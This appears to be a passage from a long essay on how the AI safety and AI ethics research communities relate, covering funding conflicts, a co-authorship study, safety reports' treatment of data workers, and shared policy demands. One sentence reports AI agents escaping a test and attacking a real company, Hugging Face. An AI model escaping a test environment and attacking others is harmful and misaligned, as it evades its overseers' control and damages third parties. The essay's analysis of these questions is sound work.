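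Even so, the critics are right about the conflict of interest, which exists whatever the donors believe about the far future. Safety organisations could reduce it by publishing their donors' stakes in AI companies and refusing to let those donors influence their choice of investigations. Epoch AI's *Funders* already lists its larger donors, including Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. A levy on AI companies, distributed by a public body, would also make auditors less dependent on wealthy shareholders.

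### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Many critics think companies benefit from warning about their own products. A warning can make a chatbot seem powerful to investors and suggest that only a careful company should be trusted to build the next one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies present AGI as an ethical duty by combining hopes for humanity with talk of "massive risks". Gebru and Torres add that a company can call itself a safety organisation while making unsafe products.

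The criticism that warnings about AI are marketing can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and then spoke publicly about the danger. PauseAI campaigners want to stop the AI companies, and the founder of its American branch spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for powerful models. Yet in 2022 OpenAI had argued to European officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk under the AI Act, and in 2024 it opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that the governor later vetoed. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI has supported regulation in general more than particular rules that would bind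 it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the same bill, but then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's statement to the governor is hard to explain if its warnings were only publicity.

A warning can be both true and good for business. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can escape a test and attack a real company. An investor might see this as a sign of how capable OpenAI's models are, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the attack.

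There is better evidence that warnings helped create the companies. Altman has said that Yudkowsky, who now wants to shut AI development down, got him and many others interested in AGI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some of Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI more safely. Each new company could argue that careful people should develop a dangerous technology before careless people did, but each also gave the others another competitor to race.

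## How separate the two research communities are

Critics often describe AI safety as a closed community with its own forums, funders and careers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested part of this claim by counting how often safety researchers co-author papers with researchers in AI ethics, the wider field that overlaps with critical labour research.

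The study began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, published at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. It kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

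Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Of the papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords and counted as pure safety, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and counted as pure ethics, and 609, fewer than one in ten, had both and counted as mixed. Authors were scored the same way, based on all their papers.

### Who writes with whom

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of collaborations that link two people in the same camp. For example, a field might have ten pairs of co-authors: five who both work on safety, three who both work on ethics, and two with one person from each camp. Eight of the ten pairs are within a camp, so homophily would be 80%.

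Safety researchers belong to seven of the pairs, and five of those (71%) are between two safety researchers. Ethics researchers belong to five, of which three (60%) are between two ethics researchers. Both percentages are lower than the overall figure because a pair with one researcher from each camp counts once in the total but lowers both camps' figures.

In the real network, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same camp, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving at least one safety researcher, 73.5% were between two safety researchers. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These figures imply that overall homophily would have been about 51% if the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to camp.

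Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate one author from another. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Chi, Ana is two steps from Chi. Of the pairs with one author from each camp, only 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the camp labels among the same authors.

The two communities are clearly divided, but it is hard to say whether the divide is unusually wide. Specialists in any subject mostly write with others in their field, and the study does not compare this divide with the one between, say, researchers in machine translation and image recognition.

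### Half the authors work on both

The author network covers only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 51% had mixed scores, 27% had pure safety scores and 22% had pure ethics scores. Roytburg and Miller write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field or the other, which can't be right if half the authors aren't exclusive to one field.

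The three homophily figures fit together exactly if the calculation had only two camps and no separate group for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left the mixed authors out, because homophily would then have been 100%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since that paper would need to have only safety keywords and only ethics keywords at once. Presumably, then, they put each mixed author in the nearer camp. Someone whose keywords were 60% safety and 40% ethics would count as a safety researcher, and their work with a safety specialist would count as collaboration within the camp.

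The scoring itself also creates some homophily. Co-authors share the keywords of every paper they write together, which makes their scores more similar. Two people whose only papers are joint ones are always assigned to the same camp. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so the real network looks more divided by comparison.

The distances between authors also tell a less simple story than the headline figure.

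| Pairs of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five steps, ethics researchers could reach a larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers. Ethics is the more scattered field, perhaps because it draws on law, philosophy and social science as well as computing. At seven steps, the gap between pairs from different fields and the average for pairs within a field was one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

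The links between safety and ethics seem about as fragile as links between any two random halves of the same co-author network, although Roytburg and Miller conclude that a few well-connected people hold the two fields together and that the connection would collapse without them. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure is still 86.4% when the camp labels are shuffled. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from some researchers having far more co-authors than others. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share fell to 50.8% with the real labels and 47.5% with shuffled ones.

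### Where research on data work appears

Even a perfect measure of the gap between safety and ethics would reveal little about data work. Much of the research on data work appears at human-computer interaction conferences such as CHI and CSCW, which are not among the twelve. Sambasivan and colleagues presented their work on data cascades at CHI, and Miceli and Posada published their study of Venezuelan platforms through CSCW. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), based on eight months with platform workers in Bangladesh, also addresses its proposals to designers and researchers in that field. Other labour researchers meet at the International Network on Digital Labour. The theme of its 2026 conference, at the ILO in Geneva, was AI supply chains, according to eTrade for all's *9th Annual Conference of the International Network on Digital Labour (INDL-9)*.

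The keywords have a similar gap. The published list, which shows about 80 of the 102 ethics terms, includes "labor rights", "worker surveillance" and "content moderation", but no terms for annotation, crowdwork or data work. The safety list includes "human feedback". A paper about the wages of people who supply human feedback could therefore enter the study as pure safety research, or never enter it. In a test on papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords identified 91% of safety papers but only 80% of ethics papers.

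The study also misses a lot of safety research because it leaves out preprints and online forums. Its results are therefore best read as a description of academic computer science, where both fields publish only some of their work.

Roytburg and Miller overstate agreement when they cite broad support for the research moratorium proposed in a 2023 letter, together with the founding of DAIR, as evidence that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI development. Gebru, who founded DAIR, publicly criticised the letter. The statements some individuals have signed are better evidence of common ground. In 2023 the fairness and accountability conference FAccT hosted a statement on AI policy whose signatories included David Krueger and David Manheim, who both work on catastrophic risk, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League.

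### Proposals to widen AI safety

Some researchers concerned about extinction wanted closer ties before the quarrel became so public. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, points out that many principles for preventing extinction have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and predicts "fruitful collaborations". It also states that it leaves most social issues aside.

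Later proposals ask safety researchers to take on those issues. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that the field's technical agenda alone can't deal with current or future dangers. They call for "sociotechnical" safety research. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means placing the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems around it. Lazar and Nelson also note that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

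A sociotechnical study of preference training would examine the raters, their instructions and their deadlines as well as the reward model. But this approach doesn't guarantee that researchers will listen to workers. Stanford Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, calls community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much safety work. One exception is the Embodied AI Safety Workshop, which informed the Global Center on AI Governance's *Darling, I don’t have a dream job. I don’t dream of labour*, a May Day essay on labour rights in poorer countries.

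Another argument is that AI safety research already covers more than its reputation suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, screened 2,783 papers and analysed 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with preventing extinction excludes researchers who care about other dangers, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general.

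The review's method helped to produce this breadth. The search was for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and many ordinary engineering papers use "robust". The review mostly covered peer-reviewed work published before November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk much more. It shows that many researchers work on safety without mentioning extinction, but not that they are typical of people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

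A broad field can also ignore data workers. Some of the papers on noise develop useful ways to train a model despite wrong labels, but they treat a wrong label as a fact about the data. Miceli's fieldwork suggests other questions about the same label, such as whether the annotator had time to check it or whether the client's instructions were wrong.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes the most inclusive definition. It would count every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as safety research, whether the concern is bias or extinction, and judge each on its merits. Even this definition might not cover harm to data workers, because their injuries mostly come from making AI systems rather than from the systems themselves. It would cover a moderator's PTSD only if "harm from AI" includes harm from how companies build it.

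### Work as a safety issue

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity at work. Their paper is the most direct attempt to put labour on the safety agenda. They cite a study that found that job posts for writing and coding on an online marketplace fell 21% after ChatGPT's release, and that posts for image-making jobs fell 17% after image generators arrived.

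AI's effects on freelance marketplaces may be an early sign of wider job losses or an exception. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show that job losses are AI's greatest immediate risk.

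Hazra and colleagues offer safety researchers a stronger argument, drawn from earlier work on how people keep control of society. Governments and companies depend on people's labour, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. If machines replaced that labour, people could lose this influence without any machine acting against its instructions. Someone who worries about losing control of AI therefore has reason to study the replacement of labour, even if new jobs eventually appear.

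The paper is mainly about people whom AI may replace, not those who train it. For example, it recommends that companies pay royalties, through collective licences, for the creative work in their training data. This might benefit a novelist but probably not a rater who chose the better of two answers, because that choice is hardly a creative work and the vendor's contract may sign away any rights in it. The paper's call for worker representation in AI policy could help both groups if unions and professional bodies don't speak only for the occupations at risk.

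### A shared association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was meant to bring the two fields together. It grew out of a steering committee chaired from May 2024 by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrollable AI. IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and now has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with it. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference.

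Some prominent critics have joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter with Gebru, sits on a committee of the association's council. doc.surf lists Kate Crawford, who mapped the supply chain of the Amazon Echo, as a member of its steering committee, along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

At least some of the association's money comes from the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute gave it $1.85 million in February 2025 and listed another $1.95 million for it in July 2026. These grants don't show that the institute influences the programme, but critics who distrust safety funders may hesitate to join. Funding from a labour or human rights foundation would make the association look more like it belongs to both communities.

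Roytburg and Miller wrote their study for IASEAI, and they note that even its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want IASEAI to hold joint sessions in which technical and social scientists have to write together. They also propose shared tests, for example of whether a model both resists attempts to make it misbehave and treats different groups fairly. Such a test would cover both fields' concerns about the finished model, but a model could pass it even if the people who labelled its data were badly paid.

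Their last proposal is more promising for data workers. It suggests that safety researchers could borrow methods from ethics for involving the public in deciding which "human values" a model should follow. Raters are an obvious group to involve, since they already turn those values into training data.

### Data workers in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a good indicator of how far concern for data workers has reached mainstream safety research. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), described how demand for training data had increased reliance on "ghost work" and said that workers in lower-wage countries might face graphic content, erratic schedules and heavy workloads.

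The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept this passage in a section on inequality between countries and sharpened parts of it. It added that exposure to graphic content can cause PTSD, that jobs have few protections, and that platforms move between countries to find cheaper labour. It also said the work can bring opportunities. The passage is only a paragraph long, but it fairly summarises much of the labour research.

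The 2026 edition dropped the whole section. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and no longer cover bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. They don't mention data work in this list. Data workers still appear in the account of how developers build models, where they help to collect and clean data. Bengio and colleagues warn that this stage is sensitive to labour costs and to rules on cross-border contracts, so they present better protection for workers as something that could affect the supply of data.

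Roytburg and Miller say the 2025 report largely neglects bias and fairness. This criticism fits the 2026 edition better, because the 2025 edition covered bias.

A narrower report can be just as good, because a hundred experts can examine a few risks more thoroughly than many. Bengio and colleagues also say they want to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Data work would fit naturally in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026), which has a section on how unevenly AI's inputs are spread across countries and languages. But a report on safety methods has its own reason to include the people who label data for safety training, because their work is part of those methods.

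The 2026 report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues use the result to show that people rely on AI too much. It also matters for data work, because annotators paid by the item lose money when they make that effort. If companies pay people this way to check AI-suggested labels, more of the AI's mistakes may go uncorrected.

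### What both sides could ask for

Disclosure by AI companies is probably the easiest demand for the two communities to share. Bengio and colleagues complain that these companies rarely reveal how they acquire and process training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge a model's safety. Labour researchers face the same secrecy. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes how unionised moderators used European data protection law to get documents about their own employment from companies, and analyses four cases.

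Both groups could ask companies to publish how many human judgments went into a model, what instructions the raters had, how long they had for each item, which vendors employed them and what they earned. Safety auditors would mainly use the instructions and time limits to judge the data's reliability, while unions would need the vendors' names and the pay figures. If the groups didn't press for this together, a company might release only the information its preferred critics wanted. Workers need information too, and *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) examines how to tell crowdworkers about the risks of handling harmful content.

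Companies could still withhold dangerous details, such as the prompts red teamers use to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Whistleblower protection has already brought different groups together. In July 2025 a campaign asked AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. The Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) reports that the campaign had more than 30 backers, including Russell and the anti-corruption group Transparency International, and that OpenAI was then the only leading company to have published its policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *AI Companies* gives both uncontrollable systems and unfair outcomes as reasons to support the campaign. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers, according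 to Whistleblower Network News' *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*.

The campaign talks mostly about company insiders. Labour organisations could improve it by asking that the policies also cover red teamers at vendors, whom California's frontier AI law appears to leave out. This would also give workers a way to report dangerous conditions.

Advocates of labour protection need support from other groups. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found government frameworks on AI and labour protection in only 39 countries. These frameworks existed in 78% of European countries but 5% of African ones, although Africa is among the regions more exposed to outsourced AI work.

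### What co-operation would not settle

Both communities fear the power of a few large companies. The 2025 safety report warned that such companies would probably dominate decisions about AI, and noted that three of them controlled 67% of the cloud computing market. AI Now makes similar arguments. But the two communities may want opposite remedies. Data workers would benefit if more companies competed for their labour. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition between AI developers can put those who delay a release for more testing at a disadvantage. Breaking up the largest companies could therefore raise data workers' wages but add competitors to a race that safety researchers want to slow. Strict licensing could slow the race but leave workers with fewer possible clients.

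The two sides can also disagree about automation. A method that trains a safe model with a tenth of the human labels would be a success for safety research, but an annotators' union might reasonably oppose it unless the company shared some of the savings with workers who lost their jobs.

Some people don't want a common label. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, defined AI safety to include harm to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity. Chen (2023), policy director at Data & Society, one of the institutes that study AI and labour, still objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech anchored policy in "safe AI". The investor Mike Solana objected from the other side. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he called combining extinction with the representation of minorities in generated images a "purposeful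 confusion of terms".

They have a point that a shared name can hide a disagreement about priorities. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds significant overlap in the camps' desire for beneficial outcomes, but nearly everyone wants those. A foundation with money for one more grant still has to choose between, for example, testing whether models can escape human control and providing therapy for moderators. Its choice will depend partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and partly on what it believes the industry owes to people it has already hurt.
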